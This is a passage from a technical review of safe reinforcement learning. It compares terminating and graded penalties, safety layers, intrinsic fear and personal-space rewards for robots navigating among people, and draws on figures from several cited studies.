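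These counts include tests from the very start of training, before the agent had learned anything about the boundary, so they do not show that the penalties failed to teach avoidance. In the ball tasks, the running total of violations later levelled off, which means the agents had largely stopped crossing. The total also levelled off without any penalty near the boundary, but later and at a higher number. The ball's task reward is never negative, so ending the episode by leaving the region can only lose the agent reward, and termination alone can deter it.

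The spaceship did much worse. It never learned a reasonable policy without a penalty, and its returns became highly negative with one. Dalal and colleagues found this surprising, but the incentive to end an episode early may explain it. Suppose the ship has drifted into the margin and needs five more steps to get out, while the wall is one step away. It would lose about 5,000 points by backing out and 1,000 by hitting the wall. Reaching the target afterward would recover only 1,000 points, so the ship does better by hitting the wall. A penalty on every step near a boundary can therefore lead an agent to cross it if crossing ends the episode.

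### The same tasks with a safety layer

Dalal and colleagues compared these penalties with a safety layer, a calculation that corrects the policy's action before the agent carries it out. It relies on a small neural network that predicts how an action will change a safety signal c, such as the agent's position relative to a wall. For a state s, an action a and the next state s′, the prediction is

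$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a,$$

where g(s) is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, the layer chooses the closest action that satisfies the limit:

$$a^{*}=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 and must stay below 0.9, and an action of 1 moves it by 0.1. The policy chooses an action of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. Here λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the ball stops at 0.9.

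With the layer, the agents never crossed a boundary in ten runs of each task. They also learned faster, and the spaceship learned to reach its target only with this method. The researchers attribute the difference to the terminations. Without the layer, the spaceship kept hitting walls and restarting far from the target, so it rarely found any reward. The layer prevented these collisions, which let the spaceship explore until it found the target.

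The count of zero excludes violations in the data used to train the layer's network. That data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending when the agent violated a limit or time ran out. The layer began correcting the ball 0.1 units from the boundary and the spaceship 0.05 units from a wall, because an object with inertia can't stop immediately. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time, which is reasonable for a single nearest wall but less so for a robot between two people.

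The prediction has a more serious weakness near people. If the action is zero, the formula predicts that the safety signal will not change. When a robot using this layer stands still, the layer would predict that a person walking towards the robot will stay at the same distance. This problem does not arise in the tasks because their boundaries never move.

### Penalties that let the episode continue

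*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) compares two penalties on a simulated industrial arm with seven joints. The arm earned reward for moving its joints as fast as possible for 5 seconds without exceeding limits on their position and speed. The best policy swings each joint from one end of its range to the other, so the task repeatedly brings the arm close to its limits.

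Their "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit. Their "soft" penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed 50% of its maximum position or speed. The paper doesn't mention ending episodes under either penalty, so both count as light penalties here. The third method calculated which accelerations were safe and let the policy choose only among those. It also checked that a safe choice would remain at every later decision. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 episodes after training.

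| Method | Decisions per second | Episodes with a violation | Average speed (1 = the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard penalty | 240 | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Safe accelerations only | 240 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 41.5% | 0.58 |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Safe accelerations only | 20 | 0% | 0.88 |

The hard penalty was weak. At 240 decisions per second, an episode has 1,200 decisions, so exceeding a limit at one of them reduces the return by at most 1/1,200 of its maximum. The soft penalty starts well before the limit, which gives the arm room to slow down, but it also penalises fast movements that are allowed. Violations could still be large under both penalties. At 240 decisions per second, the worst position was 25% beyond the limit with the soft penalty and 43% beyond it with the hard one.

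A low penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the arms that broke the limits gained nothing by it. The arm trained with the hard penalty was both slower and less safe than the one that never broke a limit, whose average speed of 0.91 was close to the theoretical best of 0.92. The percentages measure how reliably each finished policy behaved, not how much the results would vary if Kiemel and Kröger repeated the training.

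### States that the agent never reaches

Ending every episode at the first violation also limits which states the agent visits. Sun and colleagues studied this effect in four mazes with lava. The agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal at the edge. It earned 30 points for each step at the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Touching the lava ended the episode with a penalty of 10.

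The experiments compared the paper's own method with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and with two constrained methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of the common algorithm PPO. The table shows how many times each method succeeded in ten attempts.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 3 | 1 |
| TD3 with a context model | 10 | 8 |

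The context model is a small recurrent network that reads the agent's last few states, actions and rewards. It passes a summary to the policy and to the network that estimates how good each action is. Researchers had previously used such models to help agents apply what they had learned on one task to another. Sun and colleagues treat different starting positions in the same maze as different tasks, so that experience near the centre can help the agent in places it has hardly visited.

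They argue that the improvement comes from better generalisation, not memory, because the agent's current position is all it needs to choose an action. In a further test, every episode began in the same place, and the context model helped much more than would be expected if both algorithms generalised equally well from limited experience. Another version of the maze used random starting positions, which expose the agent to more of the environment. A designer working in a simulator can do the same by starting some episodes beyond the danger or close to it.

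The context model may also make TD3 a better algorithm overall. TD3 with the context model outperformed ordinary TD3 on 13 of 16 standard control tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test general learning efficiency, so some of its advantage in the mazes may have nothing to do with termination. The context model cannot help where the only way to the goal leads through the forbidden zone, as in the closed ring of forbidden cells described earlier.

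The same researchers trained three simulated walking robots, one with a single leg and two with two legs, to move forward without the usual bonus for staying upright. Both TD3 and the version with a context model learned to move when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued after a fall.

The two results are compatible because the states that termination removes differ in how much the agent can learn from them. A fallen walking robot can spend hundreds of steps on the ground without learning anything about walking, so ending the episode saves time. An agent that touches lava in a maze may be only a few steps from the goal, and ending the episode there prevents it from discovering that. The four-legged robot with more than 60 limits is a more extreme case, because it had hardly any permitted states to learn from.

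### Emergency stops that speed up learning

If the designer already knows which states the agent needs, ending episodes early can stop it exploring many of the others. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa recorded which states an expert visited, then ended the agent's episode, with no further reward, whenever the agent entered a state that the expert rarely or never reached. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so receiving nothing more is the largest possible loss.

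Removing states can cost the agent some return, but there is a limit to how much. Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode of H steps. The best policy in the restricted environment then earns at most

$$H\sum_{s\ \text{removed}}h(s)$$

less than the expert. The sum is at least as large as the probability that the expert enters any removed state, and an episode that ends early loses at most H points. If episodes last 100 steps and the probabilities for the removed states add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

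In return, the agent has less to explore. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a bound on the reward lost during learning that has one term proportional to the square root of the number of states and another proportional to the square of that number. Halving the number of states reduces the first term by about 29% and the second by 75%.

The researchers tested the method on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard grid in which the agent slides unpredictably on its way to a goal worth 1 point. An agent that fell into a hole had a 1% chance of escaping at each step, so it spent 100 steps there on average. The researchers turned half of the states into stopping points, choosing those the best policy was least likely to visit. Across 100 trials, two learning algorithms improved far faster than in the full grid and lost little in final performance. When the researchers turned too many states into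 stopping points, they included some that the agent needed to pass through to reach the goal.

The method worked even with poor experts, and as few as 10 expert episodes gave very good results on this grid. The researchers also tried it on a pendulum and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running animal, with 48 runs for each condition. In these two tasks, they ended an episode when any measurement left the range seen in episodes from a good policy. Without these early stops, the pendulum agent first learned to spin the pendulum as fast as possible, and many cheetahs ended up scooting along on their backs instead of running. With them, both agents learned faster and more reliably, and the cheetahs also performed better at the end of training.

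The speed-up doesn't count the work of obtaining the expert. For the pendulum and cheetah, the researchers first trained several policies in the full environment and based the limits on the best one. The method also has no safety rule, so if the expert is a human driver who regularly passes close to pedestrians, the agent is allowed to pass just as close. To protect people, a designer would have to add the forbidden zone to the stopping points, even where the expert had entered it.

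Ainsworth and colleagues also suggest two rules that could discourage freezing. A robot that never leaves its starting position stays in a state that the expert visited, so the basic method never ends its episode. One rule would compare the robot's position with where the expert was at the same time, and the other would limit how often the robot may visit each state. Either rule would end the episode soon after the robot stopped making progress. They left testing both rules to future work.

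### Agents that forget a danger they avoid

Success at avoiding a danger can make an agent worse at avoiding it if training continues. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action. The DQN controlled a player on a hill with a drop at each end. The player's position ranged from 0 to 1, each move changed it by about 0.01, and the reward at each step equalled the position. Falling off either end terminated the episode.

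The best policy climbs towards the right and turns back before the edge. A player that starts in the middle and always moves right falls after about 50 steps, with roughly 38 points. A player that stays at position 0.9 earns that much in 42 steps and can keep earning. Termination therefore makes the player miss out on many points. DQN learned a good policy at first, but with further training it returned to always moving right.

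Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the way DQN learns. The algorithm stores past experience in a memory of limited size and repeatedly trains its network on random samples from it. Once the agent stops falling, new experience gradually replaces every record of a fall. The network is then no longer trained on the edge, but it keeps learning that positions further right earn more. Keeping all past experience only slows the process. If one stored step in 10,000 is a fall, random samples of 32 include a fall about once every 300 updates, and the proportion shrinks as safe experience accumulates.

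Making a penalty larger has no effect on the network once the memory contains no examples of that penalty. Lipton and colleagues argue that large negative rewards do not solve the problem, but they do not report tests with different penalties. Their argument applies equally to light penalties, because an agent that has learned to stay out of a zone stops collecting examples of what happens inside it. This effect could not occur in the small lava grid of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. Their agent stored a separate estimate for every state and action, so learning about one cell did not overwrite what it had learned about another.

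Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F(s) of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The algorithm stores the states that preceded each catastrophe separately and trains the second network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare the dangerous ones have become. It then subtracts a multiple of the prediction from the learning target:

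$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

Here Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from taking action a′ in the next state s′, and λ sets the strength of the fear penalty. The agent therefore still receives a penalty for approaching the danger even if it has not fallen for a long time.

On the hill, the researchers set the warning distance to 5 steps and λ to 40, and every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. They also used intrinsic fear in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, where ordinary DQN kept failing at a constant rate. A warning distance of 5 steps was unreliable in this task because the pole was often too far gone to save by the time the network predicted danger. A distance of 20 worked better and gave the agent graded warnings before failure became unavoidable. Training more often on stored catastrophes did not improve on DQN, which suggests that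 the agent needs to learn about the states that lead to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

The researchers then tested three Atari games, treating each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear increased the score in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of lives lost, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives at about the same rate as without it, possibly because it took more risks to earn points. In Freeway, ordinary DQN never scored a point in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross the road.

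The fear penalty can also discourage useful behaviour near a danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 for the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but up to 0.8 for the λ of 40 used on the hill. A robot that has to work close to people may spend much of its time within a few steps of a possible collision, so ε could be large and the bound would allow a large loss.

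Forgetting is mainly a risk for robots that keep learning after deployment. A designer can avoid this by stopping training, testing the policy and leaving it unchanged. The choice of version still matters, because a later one may have earned more reward but forgotten the edge of the zone.

### Separating the penalty from the termination

Replacing a light penalty with a terminating one usually changes both the number of points subtracted and whether the episode continues. The effects of these two changes are easy to separate in the room with two routes.

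| Penalty per violation | Best route if the episode continues | Best route if the first violation ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Through the zone | Detour |
| 1 | Through the zone | Detour |
| 3 | Detour | Detour |

If a designer replaced a penalty of 1 with a penalty of 100 that also ends the episode, the robot would start taking the detour. The designer might credit the larger penalty, although termination alone would have been enough. The experiments vary penalty size and termination as follows.

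| Experiment | Penalty | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, lava grid | Varied from 0 to 5 | Always on |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues, Safety Gym | 1 or adaptive | Always on |
| Sun and colleagues, driving and gathering | Varied | Always on |
| Sun and colleagues, walking robots | 1 when termination was on | On or off |
| Dalal and colleagues | None, or a fixed size with six margins | Always on |
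| Kiemel and Kröger | Two forms of light penalty | None described |
| Ainsworth and colleagues | None beyond the lost reward | On or off |
| Lipton and colleagues, hill and pole | With or without the fear penalty | Always on |

The lava grid and Sun and colleagues' driving and gathering tasks vary only the size of a terminating penalty. Ainsworth and colleagues vary only termination, but they measure learning speed and return, not violations. The walking-robot experiment comes close to varying only termination, but it also adds a small penalty. None of the six studies tests several penalty sizes both with and without termination, so none can show how the two interact. HASARD, the 2025 Doom benchmark, has a light and a strict rule for the same task, but the rules differ in both penalty size and termination.

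Part of the disagreement about learning speed comes from how often the agent receives reward. If an exploring agent has a 5% chance of hitting a boundary at each step, it survives for 10 steps about 60% of the time and for 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. A ball that receives reward at almost every step near its target can learn from short episodes, but a spaceship that receives none until it arrives may never find the target. FrozenLake also rewards the agent only at the goal, yet ending episodes early helped there because it cut out time stuck in holes and kept the states on the expert's route.

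More frequent reward helps only if it leads the agent along a safe path. The Safety Gym robots earned reward for approaching the goal and learned to crash on the way to it. The same problem appeared in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, where shaping based on straight-line distance increased early deaths.

The studies also differ in whether an agent has to recover after a violation. The industrial arm could exceed a limit and move back, and the baseline agents in the ordinary Safety Gym tasks could drive out of a hazard. An agent whose episodes always end at the boundary gets no practice at recovering. Dalal and colleagues defend termination by comparing it with real industrial systems, where a cautious backup controller takes over when the system reaches a limit, so the learned policy does not have to recover by itself.

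A robot without such a backup needs a different test, because a person can step close to it before it can react. To see whether training has prepared the robot for this, testers could start episodes with it already inside the zone and measure how long it takes to leave and how close it comes to the person on the way.

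## Robots among people: graded discomfort penalties and terminal collision penalties

Researchers who train robots to move through crowds often use both kinds of penalty. The robot loses a little reward when it comes too close to someone, and the loss usually grows as the gap shrinks. It loses much more if it hits someone, and the collision commonly ends the episode. The forbidden zone then has an outer ring with a light penalty and a core with a terminating one. In *gym-collision-avoidance*, a simulator for this research, an episode ends when an agent reaches its goal, collides or runs out of time. How close the robot comes to people depends on how the two penalties compare with each other and with the value of arriving early.

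### One reward function, term by term

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated robot to cross a circle with a radius of 4 metres while simulated people crossed it too. If d is the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during a time step, the reward for that step is

$$r=\begin{cases}-0.25 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (a collision)}\\ -0.1+d/2 & \text{if } 0\le d<0.2\\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

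The discomfort zone is therefore a ring 20 centimetres wide. The penalty is 0.1 per step when the robot is almost touching someone and falls to zero at the outer edge.

The robot receives no penalty per step, so it hurries only because of discounting. At a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, the paper's discount factor of 0.9 reduces a reward's value by 10% for each second of delay. A run of 10.5 seconds therefore earns about 0.33, close to the average of 0.34 that the best network earned when the discomfort penalty was switched off.

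A collision reduces the robot's return by more than the 0.25 penalty, because the robot also loses the goal reward. If it would have reached the goal in 5 seconds, that reward has a discounted value of 0.59, so the collision reduces the return by 0.84. The table shows how long the robot could stay in the ring before the discomfort penalties add up to the same loss. The calculation uses steps of a quarter of a second and ignores discounting during the stay.

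| Gap to the person | Penalty per step | Time that costs as much as the 0.25 penalty | Time that costs as much as the whole collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost touching | 0.1 | 0.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 5 cm | 0.075 | 0.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 10 cm | 0.05 | 1.3 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 15 cm | 0.025 | 2.5 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

The penalties for three steps of near contact add up to more than the collision penalty. A collision is worse than a close pass mainly because the robot loses the goal reward, which accounts for about 70% of the total here.

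The penalty for briefly entering the ring is small. With the goal 5 seconds away, arriving a second later lowers the return by about 0.06, while one step at a gap of 10 centimetres lowers it by 0.05. If going around the person takes an extra second, the best policy is to squeeze past. With the goal 10 seconds away, the same delay lowers the return by only 0.035, and the best policy is to go around. The best policy therefore leaves people less room as the robot nears its destination, which a designer is unlikely to have intended.

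The total discomfort penalty for each second in the ring also depends on the length of a time step. Halving the step without changing the formula doubles that total, while the collision penalty stays at 0.25.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of steering the robot in 500 test runs with people who reacted to it. ORCA is a rule-based method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. CADRL is an older learned method that bases each decision on a single person, and LSTM-RL processes people one after another. The network Chen and colleagues developed learns how much attention to give each person.

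| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Time within 20 cm of someone | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0% | 0% | 12.3 seconds |
| CADRL | 94% | 3% | 10% | 10.8 seconds |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 2% | 5% | 11.3 seconds |
| Attention network | 100% | 0% | 3% | 10.6 seconds |

CADRL and LSTM-RL had similar collision rates, but CADRL spent twice the share of its time within 20 centimetres of someone. The attention network's collision rate rounds to zero, yet it still spent about a third of a second per run that close. The experiment compares networks rather than penalties, so it can't show how much the discomfort penalty contributed.

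### Wider zones for children and older people

A ring of 20 centimetres is narrow, and it is the same for everyone. Kästner, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Navigational Safety in Crowded Environments using Semantic-Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Navigation*, gave simulated adults, children and older adults zones of different sizes. They trained one robot with fixed circular zones and another with zones that changed with a person's speed v, in metres per second:

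$$\text{length}=1.5\,v+\text{fixed radius},\qquad \text{angle}=330^\circ\,e^{-2.1v}+30^\circ .$$

A person who stands still has a full circle. As the person speeds up, the zone becomes longer and narrower. At the average speeds in the simulation, the formulas give these zones:

| Person | Speed | Fixed radius | Length of the moving zone | Angle of the moving zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.9 m | 124° |
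| Child | 0.4 m/s | 1.2 m | 1.8 m | 172° |
| Older adult | 0.1 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.65 m | 297° |

The robot earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 4 for a collision. In a fixed zone, it lost 0.08 per step at the edge and up to 0.22 towards the centre. It would have to spend 50 steps just inside the edge to lose as much as it would in a collision. In a moving zone, the penalty rose from zero at the edge to 0.15 next to the person.

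| Result | No zones | Fixed zones | Moving zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 26.25% | 8.25% | 6.25% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 70.75% | 88% | 93.75% |
| Average time inside people's zones | 2.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Average travel time | 17.5 seconds | 19.1 seconds | 22.3 seconds |

Both robots with zones collided much less often than the one without. The robot with fixed zones spent the least time near people, but the one with moving zones had the fewest collisions, so which of the two did better depends on the measure.

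The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The robot without zones received only laser range readings, while the other two also received the exact position and type of each nearby person and the size of that person's zone. This extra information could account for much of the drop in collisions. The simulator also supplied it without errors, which a camera on a real robot could not do.

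Another part of the reward discouraged the robot from making room. It lost 0.14 for each step that took it further from the goal and 0.03 for each step that left the distance unchanged. If a person walks towards the robot from the direction of the goal, the robot loses 0.11 per step by standing still just inside the edge of a fixed zone, which is less than it loses by moving away. Moving away brings the smaller penalty only after the person has crossed about a third of the zone. The simulated robot also could not reverse and needed 6 seconds to turn around, by which time an adult would have walked 3.6 metres.

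### Penalties for standing where someone is about to be

People need room in front of them, so a robot can get in someone's way while it is still some distance from them. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, therefore penalised the robot for occupying places that people were about to reach. A predictor forecast each person's position for the next five time steps. If the robot overlapped with a position forecast for k steps ahead, it lost

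$$\frac{20}{2^k}$$

points, or 10 points for one step ahead and about 0.6 for five. Where several forecasts overlapped with the robot, only the largest penalty counted. A collision cost 20 points and ended the episode, reaching the goal earned 10, and each metre of progress earned 2.

A penalty of 10 per step is very large for a design that lets the episode continue, and it can even make a collision the better option. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away, so the robot can still gain 16 points. If the only way to the goal puts it on the nearest forecast position for four steps, it would lose 40 points, gain 16 and finish at −24, while an immediate collision would score −20. This is probably rare, because a robot that stands where someone will be one step later is about to collide anyway.

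The researchers tested the method with up to 20 simulated people in a 12-by-12-metre area. The people had different sizes and speeds and sometimes changed their destinations. The researchers counted an intrusion for each time step when the robot overlapped with a position that someone actually reached within the next five steps.

| Forecast used in training and testing | Reached the goal | Time spent intruding | Average path length |
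|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 16.1% | 20.2 m |
| Everyone keeps the same velocity | 87% | 7.0% | 20.1 m |
| Learned predictor | 89% | 4.2% | 21.3 m |
| True future positions | 90% | 1.7% | 22.8 m |

The simplest forecast accounted for most of the gain in successful runs. The robot that knew the true future positions still failed in 10% of runs, so better prediction alone would not have removed the remaining failures. Liu and colleagues did not report how many of those failures were collisions and how many were timeouts.

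Here too, the input changed together with the reward. The robots penalized for blocking people's predicted positions also received the forecasts as input, while the comparison robot had neither the penalty nor the forecasts. Training a robot with the forecasts but without the penalty would show how much the penalty adds.

### A personal-space term that refunds the robot

In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (August 2026), Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon separate the reward from the rest of the system more cleanly. They trained two existing networks with four reward functions that differed only in their social term. Each function gave 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point per metre of progress, and subtracted 10 points for a collision, which ended the episode.

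Their own term draws on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep between each other. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided this space into intimate, personal, social and public zones. The researchers turned the zones into a cost in three stages:

1. Each person has a cost field that combines four bell curves, one per zone, with the highest weight on the intimate zone.
2. The fields of all visible people add up, and a formula compresses the sum to a value between 0 and 1.
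3. The robot's cost C is a weighted average of these values within 5 metres of it, with more weight on places close to the robot.

The reward at each step is −15 times the change in C. The robot loses points when the cost rises and gets them back when it falls, so this is almost the potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. With a potential of Φ = −15C and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the term splits into two parts:

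$$-15\,(C_t-C_{t-1})=\bigl(\gamma\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}\bigr)-0.15\,C_t .$$

The first part is ordinary shaping. The second is a light penalty of at most 0.15 per step, which gives the robot a lasting reason to avoid people. At a cost of 0.5, the penalty is 0.075 per step, similar to the 0.1 the robot loses by reaching a nearby goal one step later.

On the last step of an episode, the robot receives the goal reward or the collision penalty instead of the social term, so a robot that finishes among people never recovers the social penalty it has built up. This increases the total penalty for a collision in a crowd and lowers the value of reaching a goal in a crowded spot.

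The weighting in the third stage falls slowly with distance from the robot. A point 1 metre away has 96% of the weight of the robot's own position, and a point 5 metres away still has 32%. C therefore changes very little when the robot moves from 1 metre to 25 centimetres from someone. The term mainly measures how crowded the surroundings are, which fits the researchers' observation that their robots took wide arcs around the busiest areas.

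The next table shows how Liu and colleagues' network performed with 15 simulated people. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Social term | Collisions, crossing a circle | Time within 45 cm, circle | Collisions, corridor | Time within 45 cm, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 11.1% | 27% | 10.9% |
| Penalty for short distances | 16% | 8.8% | 31% | 7.9% |
| Penalty for high closing speed | 13% | 7.3% | 37% | 6.6% |
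| Personal-space cost | 12% | 6.6% | 23% | 5.5% |

With the first network, the personal-space term roughly halved the time the robot spent within 45 centimetres of someone but had a much smaller effect on collisions. With the other network, it reduced corridor collisions from 38% to 20%. The penalty for closing speed reduced them to 19%, although it had made collisions more common with the first network. The effect of a social term with one network therefore may not carry over to another.

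In the corridor, the closing-speed penalty reduced time near people by about 40%, while collisions rose from 27% to 37%. The two measures can diverge partly because Soualhi and colleagues calculated time near people only from runs that reached the goal. They argue that runs with a collision are short and would distort the averages. But excluding them removes the runs in which the robot came closest to people, and in this case the figure for time near people omitted more than a third of all runs.

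The researchers also varied the weight of 15. As it increased, the robots kept further from people and spent less time within 45 centimetres of them. At the highest weights, fewer robots reached the goal, because they avoided gaps that were narrow but passable. The change was gradual, unlike the sudden switch at the threshold penalty in the room with two routes. A crowd produces many encounters, each with its own detour and threshold, so each increase in the weight probably changes the best choice in only a few of them.

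The shape of the zone also mattered. When the cost field pointed in the direction each person was walking, robots with the first network spent 11.7% of their time within 45 centimetres of someone, which is no better than with no social term. Soualhi and colleagues suggest that such fields are harder to learn from because the penalties change abruptly whenever people turn. A zone that describes people's needs more accurately can therefore produce worse behaviour if it makes training harder.

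### How researchers measure freezing

A robot can also keep its collision rate low by making no progress. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) counted a run as frozen if the robot was stuck or moved back and forth for more than 10 seconds while avoiding obstacles. In their main test, one simulated pedestrian walked towards the robot at 1 metre per second and stopped in front of it. In another test, the pedestrian crossed the robot's path.

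| Method | Frozen runs, head-on from 3 m | Frozen runs, head-on from 4 m | Frozen runs, crossing from 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 100% | 87% | 11% |
| Learned collision avoidance | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| DenseCAvoid | 100% | 81% | 5% |
| Learned collision avoidance with Frozone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dynamic window approach is a traditional method that simulates possible movements and rejects those that lead to a collision. It froze in every run from 3 metres, even though it does not learn from rewards. The earlier arithmetic showed that a large collision penalty may cause freezing, but robots can also freeze without one.

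Frozone reduces freezing without changing the reward. A learned policy first proposes a velocity. Frozone predicts where approaching pedestrians will soon be and draws a boundary around those positions. If the proposed velocity would take the robot inside the boundary, Frozone turns the robot by the smallest angle that keeps it out or steers it behind the nearest pedestrian. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, this raised the share of successful runs from 10% to 60%. When there is more than one person per square metre, the learned policy acts alone. The researchers say that Frozone cannot prevent all freezing unless people cooperate.

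They also reported a large improvement in "pedestrian-friendliness". On this measure, a robot that passes behind someone automatically receives 10, while any other robot receives its smallest distance from a pedestrian in metres. Much of the difference between 10 and the other methods' scores of about 0.6 to 1.5 in the crossing tests therefore comes from the scoring rule.

*DenseCAvoid* (Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues, 2020), one of the methods in the table, does combine penalties in the usual way. The robot gained 20 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 for a collision. It also lost points for being near obstacles and for turning sharply. It used a depth camera, a laser scanner and forecasts of where pedestrians would move.

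| Distance from the obstacle | Frozen, camera only | Frozen, camera and laser | Frozen, with forecasts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 53% | 33% | 5% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 27% | 0% | 0% |

More information reduced freezing when the robot had room to act on it, but nothing reduced it at under a metre. DenseCAvoid never froze at 1.5 to 2 metres in this test, but it froze in every run of the Frozone test that began with a pedestrian 3 metres away. In that test, the pedestrian kept walking towards the robot and then blocked its way. A freezing rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the robot was tested.

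The network can affect how a robot moves even when the reward stays the same. In one test case that Chen and colleagues illustrate, LSTM-RL slowed down sharply for about 4 seconds to avoid the crowd, while CADRL passed people aggressively. The attention network found a gap through the middle.

### Crowds denser than those in training

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained robots in a much tighter space, a 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians, and tested them with up to 21. With 21 pedestrians, a random spot has on average about 1.5 people within 45 centimetres, so a robot could not keep the personal distance used by Soualhi and colleagues.

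Zhang and colleagues measured freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot moved slower than a set speed. This measure includes short pauses that the 10-second rule in the Frozone tests would exclude. Their robot froze in less than 1% of time steps at every density, while ORCA froze more as density rose.

They write that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, and give this as a reason for adding a social term to the reward. Their experiments do not test this claim, because every version of the reward included the same collision penalty. Collisions also do not appear to have ended the episode, since the researchers counted several per run and recorded runs in which the robot reached the goal after hitting someone.

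The social term is potential-based, and its potential falls as the robot gets further from its goal or closer to people, with separate penalties for an intimate and a personal zone. A scaling factor reduces the penalty for each person as more people surround the robot, because the combined penalty of a dense crowd could otherwise outweigh the goal. The researchers point out that the guarantee that a potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged does not formally apply, because the robot sees only part of the situation while the potential uses all of it.

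The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Reward | 11 people | 15 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social term | 95.8% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| Social term without scaling | 97.8% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Social term with scaling | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |

At crowd densities used in training, the social term made little difference. With 21 people, the full version's rate of collision-free success was 6.8 percentage points higher than that of the version without the social term, though the latter's results had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across five random seeds. The comparison doesn't show whether the social term reduced freezing, because it covers only collision-free success.

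Changing the robot's input had a far larger effect than any change to the penalties. The robot normally received the positions of a limited number of its nearest neighbours, sorted by distance. Removing the limit cut the success rate with 21 people from 86.4% to 2%, because the larger crowd activated inputs that had never been used in training. A robot that has learned to respect people's space in moderate crowds could therefore lose that ability in a denser one for reasons unrelated to its reward.

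The full system reached the goal in more than 98% of runs at every density. With 21 people, it must have touched at least one person in more than a tenth of all runs and then continued to the goal. The success and freezing rates alone would not have revealed these contacts.

### Simulated people and real ones

Collision rates also depend on how the simulated people behave. In another test, Chen and colleagues simulated people who avoided one another but ignored the robot.

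| Method | Collisions when people ignore the robot | Collisions when people react to it |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 57% | 0% |
| CADRL | 22% | 3% |
| LSTM-RL | 3% | 2% |
| Attention network | 0% | 0% |

The two versions also differed in that Chen and colleagues switched off the discomfort penalty when people ignored the robot, and gave ORCA an extra margin of 10 centimetres when people reacted to it. But ORCA does not use the reward, so the missing penalty can't explain its 57% collision rate. The most likely reason for the bulk of the improvement is that people stepped aside. A low collision rate in a crowd that reacts may therefore be due as much to the simulated people as to the robot.

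A robot can learn to exploit people's tendency to move out of its way. If they always move aside in time, the robot never receives a collision penalty, and it receives a discomfort penalty only when they move late. Liu and colleagues made their simulated people ignore the robot because it might otherwise have learned to force everyone to give way while still earning a high reward. Real people do react, and the researchers list this simplification as a limitation.

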